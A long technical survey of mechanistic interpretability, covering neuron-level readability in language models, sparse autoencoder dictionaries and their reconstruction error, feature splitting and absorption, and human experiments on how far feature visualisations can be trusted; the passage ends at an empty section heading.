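With g = 3, the activation is 5.7 when u = 2 and −5.7 when u = −2. With g = −3, the gate is nearly closed, and u = 2 gives only −0.3. A neuron of this kind can therefore be strongly active in either direction, and different things can trigger its positive and negative activations. Each sign is a *pole* of the neuron.

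Cammarata's best-known figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

These numbers are far from the 1.7% of 2023, but the two are not directly comparable. The models are different, the tools are better, and the unit of counting has changed. A neuron with one role at each pole now counts as two clean poles, whereas a reader in 2023 might have called it a confusing neuron with two roles.

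The figure of 90% also depends on how far down the list of activations the auditor reads. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, less strongly to other voyages, and less still to steam engines and other technology of the period. Whether these count as one job or three is a matter of taste. Some apparent extra jobs were errors by the tool, which analyzed only the preceding text and so did not detect that the *Titanic* neuron was often active just before the word "boat". Cammarata included a rough number because early reviewers felt lost without one, but he warns against relying on its precise value.

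### Can a description predict a neuron?

A description that predicts when a neuron will be active is more useful than one that only sounds sensible. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), five Goodfire researchers, including Tigges, Kowal and Cammarata, tested in November whether descriptions of neurons could make such predictions. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a small learned router sends each token to a few of them.

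They first asked how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. If a model had a loss of 2, meaning it gave the correct next token a probability of 13.5% on average (averaging the logarithms), a rise of that size would lower the probability to about 12.8%. Because the loss rose so little, someone who reads only the strongly active neurons will miss relatively little of what the model uses on ordinary text.

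Tigges and colleagues then asked how many different things each neuron does. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped its strong activations by these connections rather than by the texts that caused them. They call each group a mode. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for the vast majority of their effect. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for "Tornado". Two activations that look unrelated to a reader can belong to the same mode if the network handles them in the same way, which seems a fairer standard than a human's sense of what goes together.

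Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and another AI model had to predict each neuron's behaviour from its description alone. Three results stand out:

- The judge could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Tigges and colleagues silenced a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back the activations that the judge had guessed token by token. In the range of strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.
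- Using the descriptions, a model could write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to rule out. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage. Among a thousand passages, it would flag about one correctly and fifty incorrectly, so the neuron would be strongly active on only about 2% of the flagged passages. It is also much easier to distinguish Colorado from random text than from Utah. The 73% is better evidence, since the judge had to get both the location and the rough strength of the activations right, and the score depended on the network's own predictions.

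All three results concern the strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence there, and they also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Earlier work independently supports some of this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a language model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and they used neurons to trace circuits.

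### What a neuron adds

Most work on neurons starts from the inputs that activate them, but one can also look at what they do to the output. A language model keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to it. Each neuron adds one fixed vector multiplied by its activation, so a negative activation subtracts that vector.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, read these vectors with a tool called the J-lens, which translates a vector into the words it makes more likely. It does this by measuring how small changes at a given layer affect what comes later, averaged over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, note that some positions contribute very noisy measurements to this average, and they built an improved version that mostly discards those.

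Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both on a question about password cracking and on one about the Gospels. In both cases the neuron adds "John" (a well-known password cracker is called John the Ripper). The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs alone, and an automatic description based on when it is active doesn't mention the name.

In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Moving neurons' outputs to other layers showed that the vectors keep roughly the same meaning across most of the network, so a reader doesn't need to reinterpret them for each layer. Facts were still spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

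The John neuron is still less clean than it first appears. The apostle and the password cracker share only the name, and a tool that translates everything into words will naturally match them. Counting them as one job is fine for predicting the model's next word, but anyone who wants to know what the model is representing would have to count two.

The difference would matter a lot to the biologist, because a protein model has only twenty letters to predict. Many of its neurons presumably make cysteine more likely. Some might do so because of a zinc finger, and others because two cysteines often form a bond that holds a protein together. A single neuron might do both, and its output would read "cysteine" each time. The biologist would still have to look at the inputs to find out which structure the model had recognised.

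Neurons are already useful in practice. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword search. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they needed no such training.

The residual stream is also where superposition may survive. Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of the model that Cammarata audited, has 442,368 neurons, and their vectors all go into a stream of 4,096 dimensions. With 108 neurons for every dimension, the vectors cannot all be perpendicular, however clean the neurons are. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the stream and little or none among the neurons, because the stream needs it far more and because overlaps everywhere would produce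 too much interference. Correcting the resulting errors would probably use more resources than the overlaps saved.

If that is right, both sides of the argument have a point. The calculations of how many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a space would still apply to the stream, and Cammarata's results would apply to the neurons. It would also explain why people who study the stream keep needing dictionaries.

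### What the critics say

The essay spread widely, and several well-known researchers objected. Their views reached the public mostly through MIT Technology Review, whose reporting *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and thought the essay would make the public too optimistic about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Nanda also thought that Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely.

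Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that technical results on language models would follow. Tigges and colleagues published their results on language models three weeks later, so "hunch" no longer fairly describes them, whether or not it did in October.

Hilton's objection still stands, because a researcher can know what most neurons respond to and have little idea how a model writes a working program. Similarly, somebody who can describe 90% of the words in a foreign dictionary may understand almost none of a novel in that language. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could therefore both be about right.

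An older objection is that the important information lies in combinations of neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* tests this on AlexNet, an early image classifier, by comparing neurons with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The neurons explained the network less completely and were harder for people to interpret. Cammarata could reasonably answer that AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, whose deep layers he agrees are messy. Repeating the comparison on his improved network would be more informative.

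The choice of texts may matter too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want to read networks mainly to anticipate surprising behaviour, so the descriptions need to hold on unusual inputs. The post suggests testing them on nonsense, on prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and on made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. For the biologist, the equivalent would be an artificial protein. The post also sensibly proposes that a description should, at a minimum, predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

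The most detailed challenge concerns the claim that few neurons matter at once. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models, 17 of them dense (without experts) and six with experts, and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In every dense family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed rose:

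| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These shares are several times the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept, partly because the 7.8% excludes their model's shared expert. That expert processes every token, and they left it untouched. Counting it, they kept about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all of that model's active neurons together, 12% were enough.

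The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly legal text to one expert, a neuron there will respond only to legal terms, because it rarely receives anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

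Cammarata's 90% describes what each pole does, so the rising numbers do not refute it. They do undercut the hope that being able to read individual neurons would make the whole network readable, because a perfectly readable neuron can still be one of 286,000 that the model needs to predict the next word.

### How neurons do on the three tests

Neurons are much easier to understand than they were in 2023. Short descriptions of most neurons in the tested models seem to stay accurate on new examples, for strong activations on ordinary text. But the requirement was that a person can tell what each unit responds to, and so far AI models have written and judged most of the descriptions. The *Neuron Persona Library* is an extreme example. It pushed every neuron in Qwen3-8B up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be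 someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. Claude Haiku, a model from Anthropic, labelled all the replies, and no human has checked the labels.

A small model has surprisingly close to few enough neurons for people to read them all. At one minute per pole, one person could read all of Qwen3-8B's neurons in about seven and a half years, and a team of eight could do it in one. Reading the dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, would take one person 175 years. The largest Gemma 3 has about 1.3 million neurons, which would take 22 years. The largest models still have too many neurons to read. With a residual stream of 7,168 numbers, each neuron has about 21,500 weights, so a trillion parameters could hold about 46 million neurons. Reading their poles would take about 775 years.

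Neurons clearly fail the test on connections. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 needs for a single token form about 41 billion pairs, which would take one person 340,000 years to read. Tracing software can pick out the pairs that matter for a given prediction, but someone who had read every label still wouldn't know how the neurons work together. Cammarata himself says that how much combinations matter is an open question.

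## Extracting a feature dictionary with sparse autoencoders

Many neurons add their vectors to the residual stream, so a single number in it is unlikely to mean much by itself. Researchers who want to find features there usually train a sparse autoencoder, which has to reconstruct each activation vector using only a few latents at a time. They hope that giving each real feature its own latent will require the fewest active latents. Often a different arrangement requires fewer, which causes most of the problems with feature dictionaries.

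### The algorithm

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list z, with one activation for each latent:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

Each row of the matrix W_enc holds the weights for one latent, b and c are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its activation and adds up the results:

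x̂ = W_dec z + b

The columns of W_dec are the directions, and together they make up the dictionary. Training adjusts both halves by gradient descent, while the network under study stays fixed. In the early recipe the loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which increases with the size of the activations, so training drives most latents to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

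Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a simpler rule called top-k. The encoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, and the main loss is just the reconstruction error.

In a top-k example for a layer with two neurons, the dictionary has three latents, with directions P = (1, 0), Q = (0, 1) and R = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder's weights are these same directions, the constants are zero, and k is 1. The activation vector is x = (1, 1).

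1. The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction, which gives 1 for P, 1 for Q and 1.4 for R.
2. The top-k rule keeps R and sets the other two to zero.
3. The decoder returns 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.84, 1.12).
4. The reconstruction error is (0.16, −0.12). Its squared length is 0.04, which is 2% of the squared length of x.

P and Q together would have reproduced x exactly, but using two latents. If many of the training vectors look like (1, 1), training will instead turn R towards the diagonal until the error disappears. The dictionary then has a latent for "P and Q together", whether or not the network represents that combination as a separate feature.

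The L1 penalty makes every activation too small, an effect called shrinkage that top-k avoids. For example, if R is the only active latent and λ is 0.2, the loss is 0.04 + (1.4 − z)² + 0.2z, which is lowest at z = 1.3 instead of 1.4.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey the designs that followed. Gated autoencoders compute whether a latent is active separately from how active it is, and apply the sparsity penalty only to the first computation. At many sites in the tested networks, they needed about half as many active latents for an equally good reconstruction, but blinded raters found the latents only about as interpretable as those of the earlier design. JumpReLU autoencoders give each latent its own activation threshold. BatchTopK autoencoders fix only the average number of active latents, so a complicated input can use more of them than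 a simple one.

Large dictionaries also tend to contain many dead latents, as Templeton and colleagues found. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. The team initialized the encoder with the decoder's directions and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed. With both changes, only 7% of latents were dead in a 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4.

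### What the user has to choose

A dictionary describes only the layer it comes from, so researchers have to choose a layer. Gao and colleagues chose one five-sixths of the way into GPT-4 and one three-quarters of the way into GPT-2 small, reasoning that a layer near the end should contain many features without being too specialised in predicting the next token. If a feature persists through ten layers, an autoencoder trained on each layer may have to learn it separately.

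A larger dictionary reconstructs the activations more accurately and has more specific latents. Processor memory usually limits its size. Goodfire's *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* describes using lower-precision arithmetic to fit 1,048,576 latents on a single processor. Larger networks also need larger dictionaries for equally accurate reconstruction, so a size that works for one model doesn't reliably suit another.

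Allowing more latents to be active at once improves the copy but makes the latents harder to describe by simple patterns of tokens. Gao and colleagues also checked whether single latents matched 61 properties they expected to find, such as the sentiment or language of a text. As they allowed more active latents, the match got better and then worse.

The amount of training data seems to matter little. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in one configuration, increasing the data from 5 million tokens to 500 million raised an automated interpretability score from 0.66 to 0.68, and a score for detecting concepts with a single latent from 0.72 to 0.74. These scores are averages, though, and a latent can't form for a rare concept unless that concept appears in the data.

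The kind of data may matter more. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on a small grammatical task in GPT-2, for which researchers already knew the relevant properties and could build a reference dictionary by hand. Autoencoders trained on sentences from the task came close to the reference, while those trained on general text did worse on every test. The task-specific autoencoders also got more tuning, so the comparison is not quite fair. Still, a biologist interested in metal-binding proteins might benefit from training on many of them, though the dictionary will be worse for other proteins.

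### What the dictionary leaves out

Whatever the decoder fails to reproduce is the reconstruction error, x − x̂. The usual summary is the share of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − μ‖²)

Here μ is the average activation vector, so a score of zero means the dictionary does no better than always predicting the average.

A dictionary can explain nearly all the variance in a model's activations and still miss much of what lies outside a single direction. Many language models produce enormous activations on a few tokens, nearly all along one direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, all other directions together account for only about one part in 890 of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries that left 33% of this remainder unexplained. That is only 0.04% of the total variance, so the dictionaries still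 explained 99.96% overall.

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the output. This reduced the error on everything else by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, with the same number of active latents. In the other models they tested, the reduction was only 1 to 5%. The step takes little compute and is probably worth taking when training any dictionary, but considerable error remains.

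Much of this error can be predicted from the activations, unlike random noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied public dictionaries for three language models. They collected about 247,000 activation vectors and fitted linear formulas, which use only weighted sums of the activations, to predict each error. They report that these formulas can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm (its length). The figures vary between dictionaries, from 15 to 72% for the vector and from 70 to 95% for the squared length.

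So the dictionaries repeatedly miss the same parts of the space, and larger ones fail mostly on the same contexts as smaller ones. A small dictionary's error on each token, multiplied by a constant, predicted a large dictionary's error on that token quite well. In practice, a biologist could estimate from the activations alone which positions in a protein the dictionary reconstructs poorly, and be more careful there.

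Engels and colleagues suspect that the predictable part of the error consists partly of features the dictionary has not learned yet. In the middle layers, that part shrank as dictionaries grew, while the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant. They also trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its latents were somewhat harder to interpret. The gap is too small to prove that the two parts are different in kind. Both parts damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part cannot be treated as harmless noise.

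A bigger dictionary may therefore never remove the error completely. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues quote the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to the unexplained share:

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 · n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of latents. This gives 31% for 16,384 latents, 22% for a million and 19% for a billion. The last figure is an extrapolation far beyond any dictionary they measured. Gao and colleagues also needed a constant term to fit their own curves, and suggested that some of the activations may be noise with no structure to learn.

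### The error in terms of training compute

Another way to judge a dictionary is to put its copy back into the network and see how much worse the network predicts. Researchers often report the "recovered" loss, which *Aligned Training* (2026) defines as

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Here H_orig is the network's normal loss, H* is its loss with the copy in place, and H₀ is its loss when the layer's activations are all zero. If the normal loss is 2 and it rises to 2.2 with the copy and to 12 with zeros, the score is 98%. But setting a whole layer to zero damages the network so badly that almost any copy scores well.

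Gao and colleagues proposed measuring how much training compute a model would need to match the original model's loss with the copy in place. Their dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on the usual measure, but with the copy in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The two figures are compatible because early training lowers the loss quickly, and each further improvement takes more compute than the last.

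Few people have adopted the measure. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report the newest figures in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, and know of no earlier ones except Gao and colleagues'. The 2026 paper's method, parameter decomposition, splits a network's weights into simple pieces instead of its activations into latents. It used about 205 pieces per token on a language model with 67 million parameters.

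| Pieces in use | Loss | Training compute for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with any importance for the input | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The average probability of the correct token falls only from 6.7% to 4.9% between the first row and the last, yet this undoes 92% of the training. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced much more of their network than Gao and colleagues, who copied a single layer. But Bushnaq and colleagues' model is tiny, and the comparison assumes that training was similarly efficient for both models.

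For a protein model, the lost part presumably includes much of the subtle and rare knowledge that the model learns only through long training, which is where a biologist might hope to find something new.

One remedy is to adjust the network to fit the dictionary. Matthew Chen, Joshua Engels and Max Tegmark did this in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) by freezing the autoencoder and making small changes to the network's weights around it. According to IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, this cut the loss of performance by 30 to 55%. But the biologist would then be reading a slightly different network from the one that made the original predictions.

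### Why the list has no natural end

The training loss gives no reason to stop enlarging a dictionary once it has one latent per feature, which would be the ideal size. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a latent for every possible direction, and so copy every vector perfectly with one active latent. This would achieve an ideal loss without revealing anything about the network.

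Finite dictionaries move in the same direction through *feature splitting*, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one. The splitting of the San Francisco latent might reflect real distinctions in the model, but splitting can happen without any. Shi and colleagues report another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues used points from two round clouds in a 100-dimensional space, so there were only two features to find. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieved a lower loss than the best two-latent dictionary for nearly every penalty they tried up to about 7.

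*Feature absorption* makes a general latent unreliable. Suppose a protein model has one feature for metal binding, with direction (1, 0), and another for zinc fingers, with direction (0, 1). Zinc fingers always bind metal, so a sparse autoencoder could represent one using both latents, each with an activation of 1. But if the zinc-finger latent has the direction (0.71, 0.71) instead, it can reconstruct both features by itself with an activation of 1.41, leaving the metal-binding latent inactive. The reconstruction is equally accurate, and the L1 penalty is 29% lower.

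The metal-binding latent no longer activates on zinc fingers. The biologist would see it activate on many other metal-binding proteins, label it correctly, and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent zinc fingers as metal-binding. Chanin and colleagues described absorption in 2024, studying it with the first letters of words. For example, a latent for words beginning with S can miss some of those words because more specific latents encode the first letter instead.

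Splitting and absorption both raise the question of whether latents are basic units. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* compares dictionaries with between 768 and nearly 100,000 latents. According to Engels and colleagues' summary, the larger dictionaries added both new latents and finer versions of old ones, as Templeton and colleagues had also seen. A larger dictionary is therefore more complete but partly redundant.

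Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary to break its latents into parts. Many latents turned out to be combinations. A latent for Einstein, for example, split into latents for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Shi and colleagues therefore caution against treating single latents as the standard units of a network. An Einstein latent is still useful, since someone looking for Einstein would much rather have it than the three parts. But this means that the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chose, partly determines what counts as one item.

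Some features may span more than one direction. Language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions. A protein model might do the same for positions in an alpha helix, a coil that makes a full turn about every 3.6 amino acids. Features like these are called feature manifolds.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points around a circle. The latents tiled the circle, each active on a short arc. Adding latents shortened the arcs and lowered the loss, which stopped improving only after dozens had been added.

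On some other shapes, adding latents still helped after thousands had been used. If a feature with such a shape is common, it can take up latents that would otherwise go to rarer features. Suppose a curved feature is present on 1% of tokens, and the error on it falls in proportion to 1/√n as it gets n latents. An extra latent then lowers the average error by about 0.01/(2n^1.5). A simple feature that appears once in ten million tokens lowers the average error by one ten-millionth when it gets its first latent. The average error is therefore lowest if the curved feature gets about 1,400 latents before the rare feature gets any. If the rare feature appears once in a billion tokens, the curved feature gets about 29,000 first.

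Michaud and colleagues analyze a general case in which the i-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and the error on each feature falls in proportion to n^(−β), where n is the number of latents assigned to it. If β is larger than α, the number of features that get a latent grows in proportion to the dictionary. If β is smaller, that number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the total number of latents, so a smaller share of latents represents new features as the dictionary grows. In one simulation with a single curved feature, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents all went to the curve.

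Nobody knows α or β for a real network, and Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries behave like this. One of their results suggests that they may not. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if the feature varied in strength, the latents no longer tiled the shape and the improvement stopped early. Shi and colleagues cite intermediate results on Llama-3.1-8B. With five autoencoder designs, the reconstructions of curved features stopped improving, but only after using far more latents than the surrounding space has dimensions.

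### Repairs and what they cost

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the Russian nesting dolls, are designed to reduce absorption and splitting. Training requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own, and requires the same of a longer part that includes the first, and so on up to the whole dictionary. In the earlier example, suppose the metal-binding latent is in the first part and the zinc-finger latent comes later. The first part has to describe zinc fingers without the zinc-finger latent, so the metal-binding latent has to activate on them.

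For Gemma-2-2B, Shi and colleagues report that this reduced absorption on the first-letter task from 0.49 to 0.05, with the same number of active latents. Explained variance fell by two percentage points, which seems acceptable for anyone who wants to trust general labels. *SAEBench* (2025) applied eight tests to more than 200 autoencoders and found that absorption got worse as dictionaries grew in every design except Matryoshka. But on networks trained to play board games, where researchers know which features to expect, Matryoshka autoencoders did no better than the others. The nesting also builds in an assumption that features form a hierarchy from general to specific.

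In end-to-end training, the autoencoder's copy is scored by its effect on the network's output, so fewer latents go to directions that vary a lot but have little effect. In one network, an ordinary autoencoder had 593 latents clustered around one such direction, whereas an end-to-end version also trained to reproduce later layers' activations had two. Shi and colleagues report that end-to-end training did less than 45% as much damage to the network's predictions as ordinary training, for the same number of active latents. When autoencoders were trained on the output alone, however, repeated runs produced different latents, and the network could reach the right output by a different route from its usual one, which makes the method less suitable for a biologist who wants a mechanism.

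A more radical repair is to group latents that cover the same curve and read the space they span as one item. In Michaud and colleagues' simulation, this would replace 97 million latents, or about 800 years of reading at one minute each, with a single circle. Delisle and Tan cite a supporting result by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that separate training runs often produce different individual latents but largely the same spanned spaces. But somebody has to decide where each group ends, and the biologist has to work out what a position on the curve means, which is harder than labelling a latent that is either on or off. There is also much less evidence about how well such grouping works than about how well Matryoshka autoencoders work.

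Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition of a network's weights into pieces is the best evidence so far that a list of what a network has learned could have a natural end. They repeated the decomposition with room for 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times as many pieces as in their main run, and it used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time. In the same comparison, two kinds of sparse dictionary used nearly all the entries available to them.

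They attribute this to a stricter requirement during training. The network's output must be preserved when any combination of the supposedly unimportant pieces stays switched on, fully or in part. If the method had invented many narrow pieces to replace one broad one, switching the extra ones back on would spoil the output. The requirement is met only approximately. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging combination, the output was still partly intact after 20 search steps but destroyed after 320.

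## Showing and labelling a single feature

A trained dictionary has no labels. Latent 4,071 in the biologist's dictionary may represent zinc fingers, but the file contains only a direction with a few thousand components. Someone has to work out what the latent responds to and describe it, and the description depends heavily on which evidence that person sees.

### Four kinds of evidence

Most tools start by showing the inputs on which a unit is most active. The biologist might see twenty stretches of protein with the active letters highlighted, and could often guess a label within a minute. But if the latent is active at 100,000 positions, those twenty are only 0.02% of them, and all are among its strongest activations.

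Sampling inputs from the whole range of activations is fairer. It would show a reader that the *Titanic* neuron also responds to other voyages and, more weakly, to steam engines. But it takes longer, and weakly active examples are often confusing. This sampling still leaves out inputs that don't activate the unit, which can be informative when they are near misses. For example, a protein that has the two cysteines of a zinc finger but lacks the histidines would help the biologist see which part of the pattern is needed to activate the latent.

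For image networks, researchers can also adjust a random image until it strongly activates the unit, a method called feature visualisation. This can in principle separate what the unit detects, such as wheels, from what often appears with it, such as cars. But without restrictions the method produces noisy pictures, so researchers add rules that favour natural-looking ones. This makes it hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the unit and how much from the rules.

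The remaining option is to change a unit's activation and see how the output changes. This shows how the unit affects the output, but not what activates it. The method is especially coarse in a protein model, which has only twenty amino acids to predict.

### What people learn from pictures

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well synthesised images help people predict what activates a unit. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit in InceptionV1 and nine that activate it least, then picked which of two new photographs activates it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% with ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline. They also answered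 almost four seconds faster with the photographs. Only ten people took part, but a second experiment with 23 found a larger gap, 72% against 91%. Experts did no better than lay people.

These are best-case figures, because the new photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the test to 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. Accuracy with photographs was about 80%, and newer, larger networks were no easier to read than InceptionV1. For two of the networks, they then made the task slightly harder by taking the strongly active photograph from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthesised images it fell almost to chance, so people had learned surprisingly little from the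 top examples about the rest of each unit's range.

The task also makes units look easier to interpret than they are. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated it, replacing the nine strongly activating images with nine from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information. Participants should have done no better than chance, but they were right 60% of the time for one network and 54% for another. They could still rule out a photograph by working out what the unit does *not* respond to. Zimmermann's team had scored the first network at 83% and the second at 80%, but the second is further above its new baseline, by 26 points compared with 23.

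Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tests that participants could not pass by ruling out a wrong answer. Participants studied a synthesised image and the photographs that activated a latent most strongly, with the active regions marked. They then either clicked where they expected the latent to be active in a new photograph, or described in their own words what it represents. For six image networks, the typical click scored between 71 and 86 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, so people can learn something about most latents. But their confidence was a poor guide to how much they had learned. They were most confident about the latents of the DINOv2 network, even though their clicks were least accurate and their descriptions agreed least with one another for that network.

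These experiments used photographs, in which most people can recognise a wheel. A biologist would find it harder to identify a feature from highlighted letters in twenty protein sequences, and would probably want to see the folded structures as well.

### Visualisations that show something else

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a synthesised image can completely misrepresent what a unit responds to. They built a small circuit into InceptionV1 by connecting two of its existing units, one for feathers and one for doughnuts, to four new ones. One of the new units distinguishes photographs from synthesised images. The circuit outputs the feather unit's activation for a photograph and the doughnut unit's activation for a synthesised image. Visualising its output therefore produces doughnuts, although on photographs it responds only to feathers.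 Doing this to every unit in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made all 512 units in a layer of a different network produce nearly the same picture without changing its accuracy.

Nobody expects such a circuit to form by accident, so the researchers also checked an unmodified InceptionV1. If a synthesised picture of a cat shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two-thirds of the layers, its activations differed from those for cat photographs about as much as activations for photographs of aeroplanes or pizza would. In the last third, they became more similar. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. That conclusion is a little broader than the evidence, which comes from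 one visualisation method and from units in the last layer, but the evidence is a good reason not to rely on such pictures alone.

They also prove that the problem is not specific to one method. Even a perfect visualisation gives only the inputs where a unit's activation is highest and lowest, and many different units can share those. Consider a unit that looks at two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white):

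activation = w₁ × (pixel 1) + w₂ × (pixel 2)

Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of two pixels, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Its activation is highest, at 1, when both pixels are white, and lowest, at 0, when both are black. If the weights are 0.1 and 0.9 instead, an image in which only the first pixel is white gives 0.1 rather than 0.9, but the visualisations are the same, so nobody could tell from them which unit they had. Since this happens even with a weighted sum of two pixels, there can be no general guarantee that visualisations will show what a unit in a deep network computes.

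Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore, not to confirm. Olah, whose work made these pictures popular, takes a similar view in the 2023 talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. He compares them to variable names in a computer program, which remind a reader what something is probably for. Decisive evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the weights that connect the unit to others.

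### One neuron, three meanings

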